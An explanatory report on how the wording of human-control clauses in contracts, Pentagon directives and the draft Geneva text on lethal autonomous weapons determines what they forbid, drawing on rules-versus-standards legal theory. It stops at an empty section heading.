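# How the wording of human-control requirements changes what limits on AI weapons forbid

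## Autonomous weapons and the texts that limit them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had simple ones, such as landmines, for generations. Newer weapons can recognise many more kinds of target and search for them over a wider area and for longer. Governments and AI companies have responded with human-control clauses, which are written requirements that a human keep control of the weapon, exercise judgement over it, or stay responsible for it. These clauses appear in contracts between AI suppliers and defence ministries, in the ministries' own directives, and in the text that states are drafting in Geneva. Their wording is rarely the same, and even clauses that sound alike can forbid quite different weapons.

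### How the weapon finds its target

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as a target, and attacks if the reading fits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), bases its definition on this sequence, whether or not the weapon uses artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines, the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to dive into. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s.

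A commander who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses the place and time of the strike, whereas one who uses an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, describes this as the difference between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what".

A weapon's target profile never exactly matches the intended target. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kilograms, so a soldier can set it off, but so can most children over the age of two. People on foot won't set off an anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms, but a tractor will, as readily as a troop carrier. A profile based on engine heat matches every vehicle with its engine running. More elaborate sensors and software can reduce these mismatches,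 and much of the legal argument is about what a commander must do about those that remain.

Two other kinds of system resemble autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted weapon has an operator who controls it from somewhere else, watches the video feed and chooses the target; neither the distance nor an autopilot makes it autonomous. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, while a human formally orders the attack, which may use an ordinary bomb. The ICRC leaves such software out of its definition, and a clause about "autonomous weapons" may well not cover it either, which is a large omission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in an online law and policy journal, cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after the aiming of a weapon.

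### In, on and out of the loop

People in the public debate often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person chooses or approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved after activation.

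These terms correspond only loosely to official ones. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in the Pentagon's glossary, an operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, even though a human can override it. US policy also does not require a human in the loop, though people often think it does. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, the phrase never appeared in defence department policy. The department's 2023 revision of that policy did not add it.

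The same weapon can also be given different labels. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack. Part of the difference lies in operating procedure, which is easier to change than the drone itself.

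None of these labels measures how good the decision is. An operator is in the loop even with only four seconds to approve a target that software has marked, and after approving the last sixty without a refusal. A naval commander might spend a morning establishing that an area of sea holds no merchant traffic, then activate a weapon that will attack submarines there for an hour without supervision. That commander is out of the loop but has arguably decided much more than the operator.

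Not everyone would accept the comparison. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military-education website, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that weapons may have to run at human speed to allow that control. But it also requires that users understand the weapon and its surroundings, and the "loop" terms don't specify how much time users have or what they understand. A weapon therefore has a human in the loop even if the person approving its use lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise, which makes the approval nominal.

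### The duties that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous weapons even without a new clause. Its duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

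The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions all assume that somebody knows what the target is. In a case the ICRC raises, enemy soldiers are using utility trucks, and a unit launches an autonomous weapon with those trucks as its target profile. Forty minutes later, the sensors might detect a truck of the same shape carrying a fleeing family. The profile covers only the truck's shape, not who is inside, so the unit can respect distinction only if it was able to rule out such trucks before launch. Even if the truck carries soldiers, the harm to bystanders depends on whether the strike lands on an empty road or beside a clinic, and the unit had to weigh that harm without knowing where the strike would land. It also had to complete its precautions before launch, because nobody checks the target again before the strike.

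The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active, and that they can do this only under strict limits. It regards an enemy submarine as a much safer target than a truck, because a submarine is a military objective by its nature and a merchant ship is unlikely to match its sonar signature.

This reasoning depends on a disputed definition of an attack. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack that began at activation, but it acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack and when one starts. A government that counted the entire mission as a single attack might try to weigh the gains from one strike against the civilian harm from another, and would probably find more weapons lawful. A clause that only repeats existing law leaves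 this disagreement unresolved.

### Contracts, directives and treaties

A supplier's contract binds only the supplier and the ministry that signs it, not rival companies or allied armies. Both parties must agree to any change, and they may fail to. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Generally, only a party can enforce the contract, by going to court or by refusing to meet its own obligations. The obvious way for an AI supplier to refuse is to switch the model off, but a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). Each party interprets the contract for itself until a court or arbitrator rules, and outsiders may never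 see the text.

A directive binds the organisation that issues it. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and every other part of the department, but places no direct duty on suppliers or foreign armies. It needs only one official's signature. A deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version, and another had issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped the word "human" from before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The change hardly affected the meaning, because the directive defines an operator as a person, but the department was free to make a larger change.

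The president can also order changes. A memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same memorandum revoked some Biden administration restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes.

The Defense Department also enforces the directive internally. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and the general counsel coordinates on their legal review. The deputy secretary may waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The officials who apply the directive therefore also interpret it from day to day.

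Gallego (2026), a US senator, sent a letter about the planned update and requested answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Congress can do more through legislation than through questions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons on 10 June. If those became law, the department could not rewrite them by itself.

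The Geneva text is a draft, and would bind states only if it became a treaty and they joined it. It comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page from the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, describes the group's mandate as formulating elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". A single state can therefore hold up a sentence, and the result may not be a treaty. The question was still open in November 2026, when, according to Travers (2026) in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, states were due to meet in Geneva from the 16th to the 20th to deliberate on what could form the basis of a future instrument.

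If a treaty emerges, its parties will amend it together. The same governments would also do most of the enforcing, and could protest or go to an international court where one has jurisdiction. Day to day, each government would interpret the treaty for its own forces. The ICRC can publish its own interpretation, which many governments take seriously, but it can't impose it.

### The parts of a clause

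Here is an invented clause, of a kind that could stand in any of these texts with small changes:

> Except when defending crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles, the armed forces shall ensure that a trained commander exercises appropriate judgement, as the law of armed conflict requires, before each use of an autonomous weapon. The ministry's legal adviser shall settle any question about the meaning of this clause.

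| Part | Words in the clause | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | "an autonomous weapon" | Which systems fall under the duty at all |
| Human act required | "a trained commander exercises … judgement … before each use" | Who must do what, and when |
| Qualifier | "appropriate" | How much judgement is enough |
| Source of the limit | "as the law of armed conflict requires" | Whether the clause sets its own limit or borrows one |
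| Binding or advisory verb | "shall" | Whether the armed forces must comply or merely ought to |
| Exceptions | "Except when defending crewed ships or bases …" | Where the duty stops |
| Interpreter | "The ministry's legal adviser" | Whose reading prevails |

Readers tend to look first at the qualifier, and campaigners and diplomats have spent years debating whether to use "meaningful" or "appropriate". Other words can matter just as much. For example, the meaning of "use" can determine whether a clause permits the weapon that hunts utility trucks, even if the qualifier stays the same. If "use" means activation, a commander who studies the area before launching the weapon has complied. If it means each strike, no commander could comply, because nobody knows of a strike until it happens, so the clause effectively bans the weapon.

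The source of a limit also needs scrutiny, because a clause may borrow its limit from other law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. In the invented clause, the words "as the law of armed conflict requires" could mean that the commander owes exactly as much judgement as that law already requires, so the clause would add very little. If "shall" were changed to "should", even that limited requirement would become advice.

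The invented exception is modelled on a real one. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from senior approval if they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, but its policy on human judgement still applies to them. The invented exception removes the duty of human judgement, so a ship's crew could leave its guns in automatic mode all day without breaching the clause.

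The clause gives a lawyer employed by the ministry final authority to interpret what it requires of the ministry's own forces. A drafter could instead give that authority to a court or an outside body. If the clause named no interpreter, the officers who want to use the weapon would be the first to interpret it, and quite possibly the only ones.

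## Rules and standards: who decides what the words mean

The more a clause's drafters leave open, the more it matters who interprets it. Lawyers call a clause a rule if its drafters fixed its content in advance, and a standard if they left that to whoever applies it. A two-hour limit on how long an autonomous weapon may run after activation is a rule, and anyone who has a clock and knows the activation time can apply it. A requirement for "appropriate" judgement is a standard, so nobody knows quite what it requires until somebody applies it to a particular launch.

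Lawyers have argued over whether rules or standards are better since at least the nineteenth century, mostly with contracts, accidents and taxes in mind. Much of what they worked out also applies to weapons. But they could usually assume that an independent court would make the final decision about what the words meant, and that assumption is often false for a human-control clause.

### A driver at a railway crossing

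*Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) illustrates the choice with two American judges and an unguarded railway crossing. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference for law students, repeats the example. Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a driver who reaches the crossing must stop and look. A few years later, Benjamin Cardozo required only reasonable caution, since a train may arrive while a driver who got out and saw a clear track is climbing back in. Under Holmes's rule, a jury has to find out what the driver did, while Cardozo's standard also requires it to decide whether that was careful enough.

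Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, defines a rule as a directive that requires the decision-maker to respond in a fixed way to "delimited triggering facts" (quoted in Shiffrin 2010). Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, treats this as a matter of degree, which he calls "formal realizability", a term borrowed from the German jurist Rudolf von Ihering. A directive is more formally realizable the more an official can apply it by checking a list of easily distinguished facts. A standard refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as good faith or due care, and the official must judge the facts against that aim. Kennedy adds that lawyers disagree about which words are factual enough to make a rule. "Competition" looks precise to some antitrust lawyers and hopelessly open to others. The word "use" in a weapons clause is ambiguous in a similar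 way, since it may mean activating the weapon or carrying out each strike.

For Kennedy, the main virtues of rules are that they restrain officials from deciding on improper grounds and let people know in advance where they stand. Their drawback is a poor fit with their purpose. If the law sets the age of majority at 21 because immature people lack judgement, it will hold back some mature teenagers and let through some foolish adults. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, makes this misfit part of the definition of a rule, which he describes as a generalisation that people follow even in the cases where it gives the wrong result. If a restaurant bans dogs to avoid nuisance but admits a guide dog because it is well behaved, it is applying the purpose of the rule instead of the rule itself.

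The two-hour limit is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. It would forbid a three-hour hunt for submarines in waters with no merchant ships, but permit a drone to hunt trucks for twenty minutes above a market town. A drafter could improve it with a table of different limits for different targets and terrain. Kaplow (1992) emphasises in *Rules Versus Standards* that how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions, so the table would still be a rule, only a complicated one. But Kennedy's warning that each additional category creates a new boundary to argue about would apply to the table, for example over whether a row of farmhouses along a road counts as a town.

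Even a very detailed rule leaves some cases in doubt. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of general words in cases that nobody foresaw. His best-known example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Schauer accepts that even a rule with a perfect fit today may fit badly in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. Suppose a drone lands on a roof, switches off its sensors for an hour and then takes off again. Timing the drone doesn't settle whether that hour counts towards its two-hour limit. *Standard Textualism*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that courts which read statutes by the ordinary meaning of their words tend to end up with standards, because ordinary language is rather loose. A drafter who wants a rule therefore has to do more than choose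 familiar words.

### Kaplow's cost comparison

Economists treat the choice between rules and standards as a question of when to spend money. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) had already analysed the precision of law in terms of its costs and benefits. For Kaplow, a law is a rule if someone works out what it should require before people act, and a standard if someone does so afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more to apply, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges that decision.

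Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to draft and 5 to apply. After *n* applications, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 5*n*. The totals are equal at 20 applications.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,020 |

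The figures are invented, but they show why frequency matters so much. For weapons, the frequency depends on what counts as an application. A ministry that applies its clause only when it buys a new weapon, perhaps five times a year, will take four years to reach 20 applications. A brigade that applies the clause before every launch of a loitering munition might reach 20 in a morning. By this reasoning, the case for a rule is much stronger for launches than for procurement.

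Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. That seems right for soldiers. A lieutenant with ten minutes to decide can look up a time limit but is unlikely to get a legal opinion on what is appropriate.

The comparison becomes misleading, however, if the party that has to obey the standard also interprets it. In the example, the cost of 5 covers both the user's work in deciding what the standard requires and an independent adjudicator's work in deciding it again later. If no adjudicator ever reviews the decision, and the ministry's lawyers have approved whole categories of launch in a standing memorandum, applying the standard might cost only 2. The break-even point would then move from 20 applications to 80, making the standard look much cheaper only because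 nobody is checking how it is applied.

Suppose also that the memorandum is lenient, and that each launch under it causes an average of 6 in civilian harm that an independent adjudicator would have prevented. The standard then really costs 8 per launch, and the rule is cheaper from the twelfth launch onwards. It is crude to put civilian deaths and lawyers' hours into the same units, but leaving the deaths out amounts to valuing them at zero. (A fair comparison would also count the harm that an ill-fitting rule permits.)

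Another difficulty is that a standard such as "feasible" or "appropriate" makes the extent of the duty depend partly on how burdensome the duty would be, and the armed forces know far more about that than any outsider. An air-defence commander may report, sometimes correctly, that waiting for human approval would lose the ship, and few people are in a position to disagree.

### Gaming the letter and stretching the standard

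US tax law does not let investors deduct a loss on shares they buy back within 30 days, so investors who want both the deduction and the shares wait 31 days. The sociologist Doreen McBarnet studied more elaborate versions of this and called them creative compliance, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. British companies in the 1980s, for example, kept debts out of their group accounts by borrowing through entities that fell just short of the legal definition of a subsidiary. Kennedy describes the same behaviour using the "bad man", an older figure from legal writing who learns exactly what the law forbids and goes as close to it as he can without breaking it.

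An armed force could easily obey the two-hour limit while defeating its purpose. If a keystroke counts as a new activation under the clause, an operator might press a "continue" key every 119 minutes without looking at the screen. A crew might also launch a new drone as each one expires, keeping the same road under unsupervised attack all day.

A standard has no such line, and Kennedy reports an argument that this makes it the better deterrent. A seller who can't tell exactly what a judge will call fraud may be more honest than the law requires. Kennedy sets out three replies. Uncertainty also deters people from harmless and useful conduct. A vague threat may be a "paper tiger" if people doubt that anyone will carry it out. And a clear rule can alert potential victims to protect themselves, as when buyers inspect goods more carefully if they know the law offers no refund.

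For weapons, the paper-tiger reply matters most. The seller behaves well out of fear of a judge, but an officer under an internal directive answers to superiors in the same department, who may want the weapon in the field as much as the officer does. Without an outside adjudicator, uncertainty about what "appropriate" means no longer deters anyone, and the department can pick the most convenient reading. Civilians under the drone also can't do much to protect themselves, however clear the rule is.

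Shiffrin defends standards on different grounds. She argues that their opacity, which most lawyers regard as a defect, can lead citizens to deliberate about what they morally owe each other, whereas a precise rule lets them stop thinking. Her argument has some merit here, because a commander who must ask whether an attack involves enough human judgement may notice things that a commander who only has to check a time limit would miss. But Shiffrin is writing about citizens and their democratic engagement with law, and a targeting cell works in secret and in a hurry. Whether its members deliberate depends a good deal on whether anyone will ask them to explain their decisions afterwards.

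Courts also produce a public record of how they have applied a standard, which weapons clauses tend to lack. Kennedy notes that judges who apply a standard to successive disputes gradually fill it in with particular rules, but that these rules are so closely tied to the facts of each case that they offer little or no guidance for later ones. Outsiders can still read the decisions and object to them. If an armed force keeps its legal opinions classified, outsiders can't see how it has applied the word "appropriate".

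### Adding a purpose test

Drafters can combine the two forms by writing a rule and adding a standard that catches evasion, which tax lawyers call an anti-abuse rule. A weapons clause might limit each activation of a weapon to two hours and forbid using repeated activations to defeat the limit. The tax scholar David Weisbach has defended such provisions partly because they let drafters keep the main rules simple instead of trying to anticipate every form of evasion.

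For honest users, the purpose test removes some of the certainty that was the main reason for having a rule. Suppose a unit's first drone runs out of time without finding the radar it was sent to destroy, and the unit launches another. Without the test, the second launch is plainly lawful. With it, the launch's lawfulness depends on whether the unit was evading the limit or just trying again, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

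A purpose test closes loopholes if it only adds prohibitions, but if it also lets the user exceed the two-hour limit whenever that would serve the clause's purpose, such as protecting civilians, the limit is only a suggestion. Schauer writes that where an institution has authority to set a rule aside in the service of its purposes, "the rule is not a rule at all for that institution". Similarly, the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09 are barely a rule for the deputy secretary of defense, who can waive them for urgent military need.

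Schauer's broader argument is that rules distribute power. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. Congress might conclude, even correctly, that 35 would now ensure maturity better, but most Americans would say the decision wasn't Congress's to make. Likewise, a police officer may have excellent reasons to tap a telephone without the court order the law requires, but Schauer would still deny the officer the authority to revise the law on the spot. Part of his reason is statistical. A procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one that produces ten, even if officials could see that some of the six were mistakes. Officials who may depart from a rule when they think it mistaken will sometimes be wrong, probably more often than they expect.

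This is probably the best argument for rules in a human-control clause. It holds even if a two-hour limit is unwise in some cases, as long as the people who want to launch the weapon would make worse errors, or more of them, if they set the limit themselves. Militaries dispute that they would, and can say that their commanders know the weapon and the ground, while drafters in a distant capital know neither. Schauer would accept that the answer varies with the institution, and he rejects the idea that rules are always preferable.

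### Agreeing on words without agreeing on their meaning

Unlike a tax code, an international agreement needs the consent of every state it covers. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international institutions, compare agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far the text legally binds its parties, precision is how exactly it defines the required conduct, and delegation is how far the parties let a court or other third party interpret and apply it. Governments can trade these against each other. They might accept a binding duty because its wording is vague, or accept precise wording because it is only a recommendation.

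Precision and delegation matter especially in combination. A vague duty can become quite demanding as a strong court decides what it requires. Without a court, each government judges its own compliance, and the word "shall" adds less than it seems to.

The best-known example in the debate on autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the advocacy group Article 36 introduced. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, attributes its appeal to "constructive ambiguity", which let states that disagreed about a ban all show interest in the phrase. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes how differently states could read it. One might insist on a human in the loop, and another might accept one on the loop. A third might say that the people who wrote the software have already exercised the control,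 so the weapon needs no supervision.

Several organisations have tried to define "meaningful human control". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, asked for full awareness of the target area, active thought about each attack with time to deliberate, and a way to call the attack off quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, asked for informed decisions, sufficient information to judge that the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Crootof considers such lists useful but points out that they shift the dispute to other words. States that accepted the second list would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper" instead of "meaningful".

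Crootof nevertheless thinks the vagueness may be a strength. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle, such as a right to life, and argue later about what it means for abortion or the death penalty. Broad terms also last longer when technology changes quickly. The existing ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is just as open to interpretation. Campaigners said it already outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which disarm automatically after a time, were not inherently unlawful. Crootof expected states to give "meaningful human control" more definite content as they applied it in their legal reviews of new weapons.

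Ten years later, there is little sign of this. An April 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still found "meaningful" too vague for practical use, with readings that range from a person with a hand on the trigger to an engineer who codes a targeting function years earlier. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems) concludes that the phrase has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard. The broad reading also has serious defenders. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* uses a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants to argue that asking only about the operator's control overlooks the designers and campaign planners who shaped the weapon's use long before. This is a sensible account of responsibility, but interpreting a clause this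 way could let a ministry cite careful engineering as a substitute for anyone's decision at the time of the attack.

Crootof proposes that no interpretation of the phrase should weaken existing humanitarian law. The concern is that some interpretations are too strict. Insisting on a human pilot, for example, could mean sending a bomber where a precision-guided munition would endanger fewer people on both sides. Requiring active human thought before a defensive gun fires could make it fire too late. Requiring the ability to abort every attack would outlaw most projectiles, including shells, because they cannot be recalled once fired. Crootof would therefore reject any definition that prioritizes human control when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

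This constraint is reasonable if someone neutral applies it. But distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions are largely standards, and the owner of an autonomous weapon holds most of the evidence on whether it reduces risk. A ministry that wanted less human control could claim that its machines are safer than its pilots, then cite the protection of civilians as a reason to read the clause loosely. The claim might be correct for some weapons, but the ministry would be deciding both whether it was true and what the clause requires.

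### Three tests for a clause

Neither rules nor standards are safer in general, so each wording needs checking against how the people applying it could interpret it. Asking three questions is enough to find most weaknesses.

Compliance with a precise limit can still be hard to observe. A two-hour limit on activation time is exact, but the armed force holds the activation log, and an inspector who never sees it can't apply the rule. Compliance with a standard is even harder to check, because an observer needs to know what the commander knew and considered. Suppliers, parliaments and rival states also have very different access to the evidence.

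One way to test whether a party could comply only on paper is to take the weapon that most worried the drafters and ask how little its owner would have to change to make it compliant. If a keystroke every two hours would be enough, or a signature from an operator with no time to refuse, the clause requires a formality rather than human control. A rule usually fails when a party does something just outside its wording, and a standard when the party's own lawyers interpret it generously.

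Reinterpreting a text often requires fewer people's consent than amending it. Changing two hours to four requires altering the number, and everyone with access to the text can see the change. But a legal adviser can reinterpret "appropriate" judgement to mean a single decision at launch instead of a decision about each target, without changing the wording. If the party that wants to use the weapon can reinterpret the clause alone, it has, in Schauer's terms, the authority to revise the limit as well as the duty to obey it.

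## Which weapons a clause covers

A party that cannot weaken a duty may still be able to argue that the duty doesn't apply to its weapon. Suppose a treaty banned every use of autonomous weapons, with no waiver, but defined them as machines that understand a commander's intentions and work out for themselves how to fulfil them. The ban would forbid almost nothing. Landmines, the Harpy and the guns that defend ships against missiles would all fall outside it, because they only compare sensor readings with a target profile.

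### The Geneva definition

The GGE adopted a much broader definition by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. The group defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life", and it must work "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

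Three sub-paragraphs adjust the definition's scope. Under 25(a), a system is covered if people set only the kind of target, but not if they determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Under 25(b), a use that kills nobody is still covered, and 25(c) lets states revise the definition later. While the draft was still open, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the paragraph as the foundation for all the provisions after it and urged states not to narrow it.

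The wording had changed repeatedly by then. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, traces most of that history in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Text | Wording | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "select and engage", including systems with "only nominal human input" | Catches token approvals |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage", or "support" those tasks | Might reach decision-support software |
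| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | A human can take over one of the first two functions and the system still counts |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Selecting includes identifying |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated"; "identify, select, and engage" | The system must perform all three functions |
| June 2026 | New exclusion if people determine the specific target or group | Leaves out missiles sent at a chosen target |
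| September 2026 | "operating together"; "is capable of"; "loss of life" | Loosens the link between components; adds lethality to the main sentence |

### What counts as one system

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination". Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, took this to mean components that the weapon needs in order to work. On that reading, a weather station is not part of a missile battery, because the battery can fire without weather reports, although they may improve its aim. The wording "operating together" might include the station.

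Sari is more concerned about networks. One drone's camera may spot a vehicle, a server may classify it and a different drone may attack it. These roles can all change by the next attack, so nobody could list the parts of the weapon in advance. States that must carry out weapons reviews under Additional Protocol I might also have to review sensors and servers that are not weapons. Sari doubts that the group clearly intended this breadth, but doesn't call it a flaw.

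The Chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided a term that they interpreted in different ways. Their reasons for supporting the new phrase suggest that they interpreted it in different ways too, with Israel apparently reading it as narrower than the old one and South Africa as wider. According to the transcript for 1 September in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed a near-identical version because it eased worries that "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially broad. South Africa liked the new wording because it could accommodate functions spread over a broader set of systems.

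### What the system can do

Israel and Greece wanted the definition to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets. Britain proposed "can" instead, with support from Norway, Canada and several others. The choice matters for a drone with an autonomous mode that its owner claims never to use, because "to" would let the owner argue that the components work together for some other purpose.

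The final text uses the words "is capable of". Shortly before the group adopted it, the Chair read into the record an understanding that these words govern everything that follows them, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. The statement appears in a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

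This reading helps classify the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that forces in Libya used in 2020. A UN panel described it as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, while its manufacturer maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. If capability is the test, investigators need to establish what the drone can do, whatever its maker intended. That may still be difficult, since a software update can add or remove the relevant capability. Sari also points out that "capable" widens the definition in a second way, because a single sensor in a network might count merely because it can contribute to an attack.

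The reference to loss of life doesn't exclude a weapon that could kill but happens not to. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar is still covered, because it could have killed the crew had one been there. A cyber weapon that can only shut the radar down probably isn't covered. Belgium raised cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons when it objected to adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. *Box I* (2025), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and doesn't belong in a definition.

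"Identifying" is harder to define, and Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's records. In the weakest sense, a system identifies something by detecting its presence, which a mine's fuse arguably does. In the most common sense, it scans an area and matches what it finds against a target profile, as the Harpy does when it compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures. Some delegations also linked the word to the legal judgement that an object is a military objective. If identifying a target required the ability to make that judgement, a government could deny that any of its weapons identify targets.

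Whether a clause covers mines can depend on how it is read. The July 2024 draft explicitly excluded mines, although Article 36 commented that they fitted the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft no longer mentioned them. Sari would leave them out because they react to a stimulus without choosing between possible targets, but the ICRC's definition includes them.

The word "selecting" creates a similar problem for the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. The gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without any input from its crew. According to Sari, however, Britain told the expert group in 2018 that such systems can detect a target from parameters a controller sets but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. A government that still read "selecting" this way could treat the Phalanx as outside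 paragraph 25.

### Who chose the target

The words "a human being operating the system" at least rule out the argument that a programmer's earlier work counts as intervention. They also make some weapons easy to classify. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut about two years earlier. People chose the area, and AI identified the targets in it. The drones' maker said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The swarm falls within the definition because nobody chose the soldiers or intervened after launch.

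The definition is less clear when the people planning an attack choose a group of targets. Bangladesh warned that "specific group of targets" might let the system pick individuals from a broader category. Bangladesh, the ICRC and others preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean that a human had determined each one. The Chair kept the original word order but recorded an understanding that meets part of the concern: the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The definition still covers a system that is given only a category and selects which objects to attack, such as a drone that hunts any utility truck of a certain shape.

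In Norway's test cases, an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, even if the operator knows who they are.

Cases are harder to judge when time passes between choosing a target and attacking it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches for the tanks one by one, on Norway's reading it is probably no longer attacking the group that the brigade chose, because the tanks are no longer in the same place. The Chair's understanding depends on who put the group together and sets no limit on time or distance, so a government could argue that the exclusion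 still applies.

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole for this reason, according to the United Nations transcript for 31 August. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Israel replied that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the timing of the strike shouldn't matter. China pointed out that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War without knowing when they would go off, and feared that a timing test would cover many weapons it considers non-autonomous. Singapore suggested that personnel need only take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. Brazil thought this would defeat the purpose, since the operator might know almost nothing about the conditions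 in which the weapon would strike.

### American, British and Chinese definitions

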